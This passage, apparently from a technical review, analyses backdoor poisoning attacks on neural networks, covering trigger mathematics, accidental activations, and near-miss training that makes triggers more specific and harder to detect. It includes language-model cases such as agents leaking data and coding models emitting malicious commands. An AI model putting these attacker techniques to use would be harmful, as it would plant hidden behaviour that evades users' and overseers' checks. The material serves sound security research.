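| β | Strength of the neuron's squared response to the trigger's direction |

The source class is half the data, so the poison rate is π/2. The source class is centred on s = S and the target class on s = −S, both with t = 0. The poisoned examples are centred on s = S and t = A. The best possible clean accuracy is Φ(S).

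Without poisoned data, β is exactly zero. The coordinate t then has the same distribution in both classes, so t² carries no information about the label, and any weight on it would only add noise. The trained neuron is therefore an ordinary linear classifier with f = Ss/(1 + S²).

A few poisoned examples change this, and we can derive the size of the change. The clean classifier gives a poisoned example an average score of S²/(1 + S²), but its label is −1, so the average error is −(1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²). The feature t²/2 is higher by A²/2 on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and its variance on clean data is 1/2. For a small amount of poison, least squares sets the feature's coefficient to its covariance with the errors divided by its variance:

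β ≈ (π/2) × [−(1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²)] × (A²/2) ÷ (1/2) = −πA²(1 + 2S²)/[2(1 + S²)]

This matches Seddik and Seddik's result. The negative sign means a large t lowers the score, moving it towards the target class. The coefficient grows with A² because the squared feature is larger by about A² on poisoned examples. A triggered input has a t of about A, so the squared term contributes (β/2)A², which grows as πA⁴. In a linear classifier, the weight on t grows only as πA, so its effect on a triggered input grows only as πA².

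For fixed A, clean accuracy is Φ(S) + O(π²), meaning that the change shrinks at least as fast as π² when π is small. Seddik and Seddik also derive attack success rates for the limit of very little poison and a very strong trigger:

with the squared term: Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] × πA⁴/(4 + πA⁴))

linear classifier: Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] × πA²/(2 + πA²))

When S = 1.5, π = 0.01 and A = 5, the factor (1 + 2S²)/S is 3.67. For the neuron with the squared term, πA⁴ is 6.25 and the last fraction is 0.61, so the attack success rate is Φ(0.74), or 77%. For the linear classifier, πA² is 0.25 and the fraction is 0.11, so the rate is Φ(−1.09), or 14%. Even without poison, 6.7% of source-class inputs would be misclassified as the target class.

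| | Neuron with squared term | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, limiting formula | 77% | 14% |
| Attack success, exact solution | 68% | 14% |
| Clean accuracy, exact solution | 93.2% | 93.3% |

The exact solution gives a lower success rate for the squared term because triggered inputs vary around t = A. The limiting formula omits that variation, which still matters at A = 5. Without poison, clean accuracy would be 93.3%.

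The squared term also reduces the trigger strength an attacker needs when poison is scarce. If π falls by a factor of 100, the linear classifier needs a trigger 10 times as strong for the same success rate, while the neuron with the squared term needs one only 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik connect this to Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. But under Seddik and Seddik's formula, the same number of poisoned examples still requires a stronger trigger in a larger dataset, so the formula explains only part of that finding.

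### Accuracy effects that cancel

Poisoning shifts the margins of clean inputs in proportion to π, which overall accuracy does not show. An input's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero. Relabelling part of the source class lowers the average label from 0 to −π, and least squares matches the average score to the average label. To first order, clean scores therefore fall by π on average in both classes, which reduces the source class's margins and increases the target class's margins by that amount.

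With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, the boundary between the classes moves about 0.022 standard deviations towards the source class. About 0.28% of source-class inputs fall in the strip it crosses and are now misclassified. The same share of target-class inputs falls in that strip and is now classified correctly. Because the two classes are equally common, these changes cancel and overall accuracy stays the same.

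When A is 5, the exact solution is less symmetrical. Accuracy falls by 0.29 percentage points on the source class and rises by 0.03 on the target class, so overall accuracy falls by 0.13 points. The squared term makes clean scores vary more, which by itself lowers accuracy somewhat in both classes. The O(π²) term omits this dependence on A.

Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves no first-order signature for a defender to detect. That is true of overall accuracy, but their proof contains the opposite shifts in the two classes. These shifts would be hard to detect in practice. A test would need about 32,000 clean source-class inputs for a drop of 0.28 points to equal two standard errors, and the user would also have to know how accurate a network without the backdoor would have been. Mislabelling the same number of source-class examples without adding a trigger would produce the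 same first-order shift, so the shift wouldn't prove that a backdoor exists. The shift also doesn't explain why accuracy fell on the target class in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign detector.

The squared detector also has no dead zone, the range of inputs over which a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero. Here are the responses of the squared detector and a ReLU unit with a threshold of 3 at different values of t, each as a percentage of that unit's response at t = 5, the centre of the triggered inputs.

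| Position along the trigger's direction (t) | Squared detector | ReLU with threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 64% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The squared detector responds to almost every clean input, on average at 4% of its response at t = 5. The constant c offsets most of that average but cannot offset the variation around it. A clean input with t = 0 scores slightly higher than it would without the detector and the constant, and one with t = 3 scores noticeably lower. This backdoor comes close to label silence, but it has neither pathway silence nor strict score silence. The ReLU unit outputs zero on nearly all of the same inputs. It also outputs zero on the trigger's mirror image at t = −5, where the squared detector responds as strongly as it does to the trigger.

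### Tests with image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on two classes from each of three image datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the means and correlations of the pixel values, drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with the same means and correlations, and fitted the neuron and the linear classifier to those points. In the results below, π is 0.01, and α is the trigger's strength before rescaling.

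| Data | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success, α = 1 | Attack success, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Squared term | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| MNIST | Linear | 85% | 15% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Squared term | 97% | 95% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear | 94% | 7% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared term | 71% | 53% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 66% | 33% | 42% |

Clean accuracy varied by at most one percentage point for each classifier and dataset as π rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and α from 1 to 5. For both classifiers, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate rose at about the predicted pace as π fell.

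These tests support the formulas, but they used points drawn from fitted Gaussians, so they are weak evidence of how the neuron would treat real images. In the theory, the squared term has almost no effect on clean accuracy, yet on MNIST the neuron with that term has a clean accuracy 12 points higher than the linear classifier's. Something outside the theory must cause that gap, and it may affect the attack success rates too. The linear classifier's 33% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 is also less impressive than it looks, because its clean accuracy is 66%, so it already misclassifies about a third of clean inputs.

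The main analysis assumes that the squared term's direction already lines up with the trigger. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a random, untrained direction would typically reach only about 2% of the maximum overlap with the trigger. Seddik and Seddik therefore trained the direction along with the other weights, with an S of 1.5 and a π of 0.1. The overlap reached 95% of the maximum when A was 4 and 64% when A was 16, and attack success stayed within three percentage points of the best that any direction could give. They also compared networks that learn their features with the same networks kept close to their initial features. At every poison level tested, a weaker trigger was enough for the networks that learned features.

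### Finite data and ReLU networks

The exact solution applies to one neuron trained with a squared-error loss on unlimited Gaussian data. Real networks have many layers, and some use batch normalization, whose stored averages can retain traces of the poisoned data. Real networks also train on limited data, which changes how a trigger affects clean accuracy.

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse linear classifiers trained on limited data. They vary the strength of the trigger in the training data and keep the test-time trigger fixed. A stronger training trigger raises clean accuracy because it makes the poisoned examples easier to fit, so they interfere less with the weights that separate the clean classes.

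With unlimited data, this benefit disappears in their model once the trigger is strong, because poisoning then mostly shrinks the useful weights by the same factor, which doesn't change the predicted labels. With limited data, the weights also contain random errors that don't shrink with the useful part, so restoring the useful part improves accuracy. For two CIFAR-10 classes with about one feature for every three training examples, these errors accounted for 19.7% of the variance of the clean scores, and the trigger accounted for about 0.5%.

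Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise in clean accuracy in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, averaged over 25 runs. The attack success rate rose with the training trigger's strength, then fell. A network trained on a very strong trigger needs only a small weight on it, which is too small for the weaker trigger used at test time. Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in training and testing, so the success rate in their model levels off instead, at 98.5% for an S of 1.5 and very little poison.

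The trigger's direction also matters. Flynn and colleagues found that an attack works best along the direction in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although they state that a trigger is more efficient along a direction of large variation. The formula measures A in standard deviations of the clean noise, so the same change to an input gives a larger A where the noise is smaller.

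In the extreme case, clean data do not vary along the trigger's direction, as with a corner pixel that is black in every digit image. Peinemann and colleagues prove that an optimal linear model trained with one poisoned example in such a direction gives exactly the same outputs on clean data as a model trained without it. The weights split into a part that handles clean data and a part that responds only to the trigger. The second part always receives zero on clean inputs, so the backdoor stays silent without any threshold.

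Peinemann and colleagues do not extend this equality to ReLU networks, for which they give only a general bound on clean-data error. They do prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU network can learn a backdoor from one poisoned example, under assumptions about how far training moves its weights. Their networks have no biases, so the negative bias in Chan and Ong's example cannot arise. A unit without a bias can still output zero on clean inputs if ordinary features make its pre-activation negative, but the proof does not require this.

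The proof instead relies on the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so a strong enough trigger can outweigh everything else in the image. The analysis also assumes infinitely small training steps. In Ahn and colleagues' model, very small steps left the bias close to zero, so even a version of the proof with biases might not produce a threshold.

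## When do ordinary inputs set off a backdoor by accident?

Lighting a corner pixel that is black in every clean digit image makes a convenient trigger, because no ordinary image has that pixel lit. Sunglasses, common words and human voices are less convenient because clean inputs often contain them or things like them. An ordinary input can set off a backdoor with this kind of trigger either by containing the trigger itself, in which case the gate responds as the attacker intended, or by containing a lookalike that the gate fails to reject.

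Let n be the share of clean inputs that naturally contain the trigger, a the share of those on which the backdoor fires, and f the false activation rate on all the others. The overall misfire rate is then

na + (1 − n)f

Suppose that 0.5% of clean inputs contain the trigger naturally (n), and that the backdoor fires on 95% of inputs with the trigger (a) and 0.1% of inputs without it (f). The backdoor then misfires on about 0.57% of clean inputs, and natural occurrences of the trigger account for more than four-fifths of those misfires. A more selective gate would lower f but reduce the total only slightly, so the attacker would need a rarer trigger to reduce it much further.

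### Triggers that are already in the data

A naturally occurring trigger has to be rare, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, because the main task and the backdoor task conflict on every input that contains it. We can work out roughly how rare when the backdoor comes from poisoned data. Let ε be the poison rate, and suppose that the network cannot tell an added trigger from a natural one. Natural examples with the trigger keep their correct labels, so among all training examples with the trigger, the share that carries the attacker's label is about

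ε / [ε + (1 − ε)n]

A network that fits its training data well assigns about this probability to the target class whenever the input contains the trigger. The results below are for a poison rate of 1%.

| Clean examples that contain the trigger | Probability of the target class | Effect on inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | The backdoor fires, at a cost of about 0.1 points of clean accuracy |
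| 1% | 50% | The two labels are almost tied |
| 5% | 17% | The correct label wins and the backdoor fails |

The backdoor works only while poisoned examples outnumber clean examples that naturally contain the trigger, so a trigger stops working if it is too common. An attacker can compensate by raising the poison rate, but then every natural occurrence of the trigger causes an error that the user may notice.

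Hong and colleagues ran into this problem with SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. Their usual trigger was a white four-by-four-pixel square in the lower right corner, but that corner is already white in some of these photographs, so they switched to a solid blue square. Photographs with a white corner could have set off the finished backdoor, although a white trigger would not have caused a conflict during training because they edit weights by hand. They also found that a unit's triggered and clean activations were further apart when the trigger pattern was unlike the normal data.

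Some attackers want their triggers to occur naturally in ordinary inputs. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses the term "benign trigger" for a condition that can arise in normal use and contains nothing obviously malicious. It lists several recent attacks with such triggers, including everyday words and the requested length of an answer. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), the triggers are grammatical mistakes that users make in their own search queries, so the attacker's content reaches more people. The paper warns that a very frequent trigger would expose the attack.

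*BadNL* (2020), an early paper on text backdoors, recommends triggers that overlap little with clean data, but advises against rare words because a human reader might spot them.

### White patches and hard edges

A gate can also open for inputs that do not contain the trigger. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a gate into a network's wiring instead of its weights. A fixed calculation on the original image feeds directly into a later layer. Because this calculation has no trainable weights, it can survive even retraining the whole network from scratch.

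The trigger for their first version was a three-by-three block of white pixels in a corner. With pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the calculation turns each value x into (eˣ − 1)¹⁰, which is about 224 for white, 0 for mid-grey and 0.01 for black. It then replaces each result with the lowest one in the surrounding three-by-three region, so only solid bright patches keep a high value. It does this everywhere in the image, so an unrelated white patch opens the gate just as the trigger does. The steps also treat red, green and blue separately and keep the strongest response, so a patch of pure red should open it too.

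For the second version, Bober-Irizar and colleagues changed the trigger to a black-and-white checkerboard. In each three-by-three region, the new gate multiplies the average response to white by the average response to black. With the first version's settings, the product is about 12,400 for a checkerboard and about 2 for a plain white area, so white patches no longer open the gate.

However, averaging discards the arrangement of the pixels. By the same arithmetic, a sharp edge with one column of white pixels beside two columns of black ones gives about 11,200, or 90% of the response to the trigger. Ordinary photographs rarely set off the backdoor because their edges are softer. If the pixels on either side reach only 80% of full white and full black, the response falls to about 0.1% of the trigger's. Printed text or a drawing with pure black lines on pure white could still resemble the trigger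 closely enough to set off the backdoor.

The second version had a higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the first, and its trigger reduced the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. This type of backdoor also has to keep its gate shut on clean data to survive training by an honest user. If the gate often opens during that training, the ordinary weights can adjust to cancel its effect, for instance by learning a copy of the backdoor's signal and subtracting it. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues searched automatically for such architectures, the only backdoors that survived further training used pixel values outside the valid range, which no real image can contain.

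### Hats, headbands and other people's sunglasses

Physical objects have many more lookalikes than pixel patterns do. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used these 3,205 photographs to train face-recognition networks, each of which identified anyone wearing one particular object as a chosen person.

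In a VGG16 network trained with a quarter of its data poisoned, the sunglasses backdoor succeeded on 100% of triggered photographs and the bandana backdoor on 98%. Clean accuracy was 100% in both cases, so both backdoors were silent by the usual test.

Wenger and colleagues then photographed people in 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often each one set off the two backdoors. They added 15 other pairs of sunglasses to test the sunglasses backdoor further.

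| Backdoor | Objects tested | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bandana | 26 accessories | Above 50% for more than half of them |
| Sunglasses | 26 accessories | 20% on average |
| Sunglasses | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | Zero for 14 pairs |
| Sunglasses, no eyeglass wearers in training | 26 accessories | Above 50% on average |
| Sunglasses, no eyeglass wearers in training | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 100% for every pair |

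Hats and headbands of several colours were among the objects that most often set off the bandana backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to their resemblance to the trigger, and the way training works suggests why a loose resemblance was enough. Clean examples reduce a gate's response only if they activate it. If few or no clean photographs showed anything worn on the head, the network could identify poisoned photographs by detecting any headwear, and nothing in the data penalised it for ignoring the bandana's colour and pattern.

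The sunglasses results support this explanation. Three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network could not treat every pair of glasses as the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues trained new networks on only the other seven volunteers, all 15 unfamiliar pairs of sunglasses now set off the backdoor every time.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because removing three people also left the network with fewer classes and less data. Still, a change from 14 harmless pairs out of 15 to none is hard to explain that way. More surprisingly, training on clear lenses kept the network from responding to dark lenses other than the attacker's. The network apparently came to rely on details specific to the attacker's pair, although the experiment does not show which ones.

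Ordinary recognition errors could explain some of the 20% average for the other accessories, but not rates far above it. A mask or scarf hides part of the face, which can make even a network without a backdoor misidentify the wearer. With ten possible identities, about one in nine of these errors would match the target person by chance.

The 100% clean accuracy did not reveal any of this, because the clean test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and showed people without these accessories. In a building where visitors wear hats in winter, the hats would often set off the bandana backdoor. An attacker can reduce accidental activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of objects that resemble the trigger to the training data, a form of near-miss training.

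The earrings caused misfires for a different reason. Face-recognition networks rely mostly on the face and largely ignore its edges, so the earrings were a weak signal. In VGG16, the attack succeeded on only 69% of triggered photographs, and clean accuracy fell to 92%. In DenseNet, clean accuracy fell to 63%. Wenger and colleagues found that the misclassified clean faces tended to get the target person's label. Their explanation is that the network could not rely on the earrings, so it associated facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target label, and clean photographs contained the same features.

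Researchers tested the role of position by moving the trigger objects. When they digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, the attack on VGG16 succeeded 99% of the time and clean accuracy was 100%. Moving the bandana to the neck lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 93% in VGG16 and to 66% in a ResNet-50. A trigger that is hard for the model to detect can thus cause more clean inputs to activate the backdoor than a conspicuous one, because the model learns to respond to whatever else the poisoned examples share.

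### Ordinary words

The frequency of trigger words is easier to measure than that of physical triggers such as hats, and attackers can require several words together. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied backdoors in language models that can call tools such as web search. Each trigger consisted of one to five ordinary words from a specialist field, all of which had to appear somewhere in the query. The paper measured false activations in three models on 5,000 general-purpose queries.

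| Words in the trigger | False activation rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% | 94.3–96.6% |
| 2 | 0.2–0.3% | 95.8–97.4% |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% | 96.7–98.1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 97.9–98.8% |

Requiring a second word in the trigger cut the false activation rate by about three-quarters, and the attack also became slightly more reliable. Raising a threshold would also have reduced false activations, but the backdoor would then have missed more real triggers.

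The low rates apply to people outside the trigger's field. Zhang and Pei chose words that were more than ten times as frequent in the field as on the web in general, and combined words that often occur together there. One trigger was "memory" plus "care", in a model aimed at people who look after relatives with Alzheimer's disease. Those users will type both words on their own. The attacker counts these activations as successes, but a user or tester in that field would see the backdoor fire far more often than it does on general queries.

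A common trigger word does not always cause many misfires, though. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used everyday words as triggers for backdoors that made a coding model output a malicious command. Masked diffusion models fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. The word "given" appeared in 23% of the clean coding instructions used for training, and "function" in 15%. The attacks succeeded on 92% and 87% of triggered prompts, respectively, but neither backdoor fired on any of 100 clean prompts.

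If those 100 prompts were typical, about 23 contained "given", and a backdoor that responded to the word anywhere would have fired on about 21. The model must have responded to something other than the word's mere presence. The trigger always came at the front of the message, so the model may have learned to respond to "given" in that position, or to a word that does not fit the sentence after it. The many clean instructions with "given" in its usual place would have taught the model to ignore it there, much as the eyeglass wearers taught the face-recognition network to ignore other glasses.

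A rare trigger word has few such counterexamples in the clean data, which may be why the trigger worked almost equally well anywhere in the prompt in the backdoored models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested. The gate also failed to reject lookalikes, since varied forms of the trigger set off the harmful behaviour too.

Counting misfires also requires knowing how often the model would behave the same way without the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested one backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 18% of the same requests when the trigger was absent, but they attribute this to the model's existing tendency to answer such requests rather than to the backdoor. Another backdoored model produced its malicious command, or something close to it, on 2% of clean coding prompts. These cases look like real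 misfires, because a coding model is unlikely to produce such a command without a backdoor.

### A few unlucky voices

An average can hide large differences between people. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech models so that one person's natural voice made the model replace the transcript with a fixed phrase. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. On the transcription model Whisper-medium, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of her recordings and misfired on 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. On Parakeet, another transcription model, the figures were 97.0% and 0%.

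Two models that combine speech recognition with a language model were less selective, and their misfire rates depended heavily on the test recordings. The larger one misfired on 0.2% of the recordings in one public collection and 19.5% in another. The smaller one misfired on 4.3% and 26.1% of the same collections, and the latter rate varied greatly between training runs.

Krčo and colleagues also tested whether voices similar to a target speaker's set off the backdoor. For each of five target speakers, they tested Whisper models on the 16 people whose voices were closest to the target's, on people of the same gender and on people with the same accent, using 20 recordings per person. They measured closeness by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a speaker-recognition system produces to represent each voice.

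In the largest Whisper model, the Judi Dench backdoor misfired on 22 of the 320 recordings (6.9%) in the same-accent group. All 22 came from two of the 16 speakers and made up 55% of those two speakers' recordings. With Naomi Watts as the target, Whisper-medium misfired on 10.9% of recordings from the closest voices, and these misfires were spread across 10 of the 16 speakers. With Michael Sheen as the target, the backdoor almost never misfired in any group.

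Some of the voices closest to a target had high misfire rates, but similarity alone did not explain which speakers set off the backdoor. One likely reason is that the embeddings came from a separate system. Two voices can be far apart in that system's embeddings and still share the features the backdoored model learned to use.

### What a misfire rate means in use

Zhang and Pei's two-word triggers typically have a false activation rate of 0.2%. In a service that handles a million queries a day, this rate means that ordinary inputs set off the backdoor by accident 2,000 times a day. If the attacker uses the trigger ten times a day, about 99.5% of all activations are accidental.

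A short test can easily miss misfires this rare. A tester who tries 500 ordinary queries has a 37% chance of seeing none. For "given", zero misfires in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 misfires a day in the same service.

Whether anyone notices misfires also depends on how they are spread across users and what they look like. At a uniform rate of 0.2%, a person who sends ten queries a day sees one misfire every 50 days on average, and may dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. Someone whose voice sets off a speech backdoor 55% of the time has a 98% chance of seeing the attacker's phrase within five recordings, if the recordings are independent, and the phrase is hard to overlook because it replaces the transcript. An extra tool call that leaves the visible answer unchanged could happen 2,000 times a day and appear only in the service's logs.

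## How does training on near-miss examples make a trigger more specific?

In Wenger and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, some volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses, and training on their photos taught the network to ignore glasses other than the attacker's. An attacker can also supply such counterexamples deliberately. These near-miss examples are training inputs that contain an altered or incomplete trigger but keep their correct labels.

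In ordinary poisoning, every training input either contains the exact trigger and carries the attacker's label, or contains no trigger and carries the correct label. Without near-misses, the data don't determine how the network should respond to an almost-correct trigger.

### Where an ordinary gate closes

Take a trigger that consists of a single white pixel, with a value of 1, in a place where clean images are always black, with a value of 0. Let a ReLU unit have a weight w on this pixel and a bias b. If x is the pixel's value, d is its distance from the trigger, 1 − x, and λ is the unit's response to the exact trigger, w + b, then the formula for Cao and colleagues' switch reduces to

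output = max(0, λ − wd)

The gate is open whenever wd < λ, so it is open at any distance d below λ/w. Doubling w while λ stays the same halves this radius.

If λ is 1, any weight of 1 or more makes the unit output 1 on the trigger and 0 on clean images, so all these weights fit the training data equally well. The gate stays open for every shade of grey if the weight is 1, but closes as soon as the pixel is 1% too dark if the weight is 100.

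Training tends to produce a wide gate. The pixel has a value of 1 in every poisoned example, so a step that strengthens the unit's response raises w and b by equal amounts. Suppose w starts at 2 and b at −1, which gives a radius of 0.5. If both rise by 0.5, the radius grows to 0.8. Clean images still leave the unit at zero, so they contribute no gradient to w or b until the bias rises above zero and the gate opens for them too. Training may stop well before that, because the gradients from poisoned examples shrink once the network confidently gives them the target label.

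Real triggers have many features, and the training data do not settle which of them the network should use. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in a small language model adapted to flag malicious prompts. The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. It made the model label malicious prompts as harmless. These are the results for a model trained on 50 poisoned examples:

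| Phrase at the start of the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Similar citations of other standards, with a section number | 17% |
| Section number alone | 5% |

The model had mostly learned to respond to "RFC" and ignored the number after it. When Lelle used the same trigger in another model, Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor depended on the word "per" instead. It succeeded on 90% of prompts after any phrase that began with lowercase "per", and on 5% after other phrases. Both rules fit the training data, in which "per" and "RFC" always appeared together.

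The first model's backdoor also became less specific as it became more reliable. With 20 poisoned examples, it succeeded on 53% of prompts with the exact trigger and 26% of prompts with other RFC citations. With 25, it succeeded on 100% and 92%. These figures come from only one model at each level of poisoning, but the change is large and fits the one-pixel example, where a stronger response to the trigger also let a wider range of inputs activate the backdoor.

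### What a near-miss changes

Suppose the training set also includes a near-miss in which the pixel has a value of 0.75 and the label is correct. With a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, the unit outputs 0.5 on this example. This output raises the target class's score on an image of another class, so the loss goes up.

To reduce the loss, training lowers the bias by some small amount a and the weight by 0.75a, since the near-miss input is 0.75. This weakens the response to the exact trigger by 1.75a, so training on the poisoned examples then raises the weight and bias by 0.875a each, which restores the original response. The weight has now risen by a net 0.125a, and the bias has fallen by the same amount. The unit responds to the trigger as strongly as before, but less strongly to the near-miss.

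If this continues until the near-miss no longer activates the unit, the weight reaches 4 and the bias −3.

| Pixel value | Distance from trigger | Output with weight 2, bias −1 | Output with weight 4, bias −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact trigger) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 (near-miss) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 (clean image) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weight has doubled and the radius has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25. Once the unit outputs zero on the near-miss, that example no longer affects it, so the gate narrows only as far as the near-miss. A pixel value of 0.9 still opens it. Narrowing the gate further would take a near-miss more like the trigger.

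Near-miss examples make a trigger less specific if they carry the attacker's label. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, used the name "James Bond" to make a language model misclassify texts. The attack success rate was 86.76% for the full name, 42.73% for "James" and 40.76% for "Bond". The model misclassified about 20% of texts even without a trigger, so "James" alone flipped about 28% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, compared with about 83% for the full name.

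Sivapiromrat and colleagues then trained models on several triggers at once. When the extra triggers were names that the model represents similarly, the success rate for "James" alone rose to 70.90%. With less similar names it was 43.00%, almost the same as with one trigger. The additional poisoned examples therefore made the original trigger less specific only when their triggers were similar to it.

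### Measuring how narrow the gate is

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, measure a backdoor's specificity by how far someone can alter the trigger before it always stops working. They call this measure exclusivity:

exclusivity = 1 − (r/R)ᵏ

Here r is the size of the largest alteration after which the trigger can still work, and R is the size of the largest alteration possible within the allowed pixel values. Both are Euclidean distances. The exponent k is the range of pixel values multiplied by the square root of the number of values in the trigger. An exclusivity of 0% means that even a trigger altered as much as possible can still work, and 100% means that only the exact trigger works.

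In the one-pixel example, R and k are both 1. If any response from the unit counts as an activation, the near-miss raises exclusivity from 50% to 75%.

Qiu and colleagues added near-misses to a BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10 whose trigger was a patch of six by six random pixels. Exclusivity rose from 0% to 84.55%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 100% to 99.98%. Clean accuracy was 94.85%, close to the 94.69% of a network without a backdoor. Exclusivity was higher when the near-misses were more like the real trigger, as expected from the one-pixel example. For a trigger made of a faint picture blended into the whole image, exclusivity rose much less, from 0.99% to 16.18%.

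The gate is wider than the jump to 84.55% suggests. A colour patch of this size has 108 values, so k is about 10.4, and a small change in r/R has a large effect on exclusivity. In a related test on the same dataset, the largest working alteration that Qiu and colleagues found shrank by only 14%, from 7.76 to 6.68, so some heavily altered triggers still worked. The search that produced these distances may also have missed larger alterations that work.

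But r describes only the farthest point at which the gate opens. A region in 108 dimensions that shrinks by 14% in every direction keeps only about a ten-millionth of its volume. So a randomly altered trigger could have become much less likely to work even though the farthest working trigger moved only slightly.

Higher specificity weakens defences that search for approximate versions of a trigger, but a search can still find phrases related to it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for a backdoored Llama 2 model's trigger, a tag containing the word "deployment". The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

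### Parts of a trigger sentence

Ordinary users are unlikely to write exactly the same long sentence as a backdoor's trigger, but they can still set it off by accident because parts of the sentence can be enough. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. They backdoored BERT, an early language model, to misjudge whether film reviews were positive or negative when the reviews contained the trigger "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend".

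| Text added to the review | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full trigger sentence | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.59% |

A model without a backdoor gave the target label to only 6–7% of reviews after the same additions. The backdoored model relied much more on some parts of the sentence than on others, and several of the parts it relied on most might well appear in real reviews.

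Yang and colleagues define the false triggered rate of a phrase as the share of inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns the target label when they contain the phrase. For a whole trigger, they average this rate over parts of it that people might write, five in their experiments. They insert these phrases into test inputs because too few may contain them naturally.

The false triggered rate therefore assumes that a lookalike is present, whereas the false activation rate also depends on how often that happens.

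A more specific backdoor responds only when three chosen words all appear, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The near-miss training examples contain two of the three words and keep their correct labels. They have to come from both classes, because if all of them were negative reviews, the model could learn that two of the words indicate a negative review, which would create a second backdoor.

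| Data | Attack success, sentence trigger | Attack success, with near-misses | False triggered rate, sentence trigger | False triggered rate, with near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 95.97% | 95.66% | 63.85% | 8.35% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.50% | 99.98% | 55.23% | 4.11% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.54% | 97.18% | 72.02% | 5.50% |
| Twitter posts | 99.98% | 99.97% | 88.00% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw comments | 99.49% | 98.50% | 99.23% | 10.27% |

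On the film reviews, ordinary mistakes could account for most of the remaining 8.35%, since the rate is 6–7% without a backdoor. The near-misses may not explain all of the improvement, because Yang and colleagues changed only the model's representations of the three words, whereas the ordinary attack retrained the whole model.

They also looked at attention scores, which show how strongly the model draws on each word. In the ordinary backdoored model, attention concentrated on the trigger sentence and stayed high when only part of it was present. In the more specific model, attention concentrated on "friends" when all three words appeared, but looked much like that of a model without a backdoor when one was missing. These are illustrative examples, but they suggest that the missing word stops the signal before the final decision instead of weakening it.

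### Triggers from other images

A near-miss can also be a valid trigger on the wrong image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) used a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, intended to work only on that image. During training, they therefore also added triggers generated for one image to other images and kept the correct labels.

A cross-trigger test measured how accurately the network classifies images that carry another image's trigger. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 88.16% of these images, compared with 94.65% of clean images, and the attack succeeded on 99.32% of images with their own triggers. Cross-trigger accuracy was 95.25% on handwritten digits and 96.80% on traffic signs.

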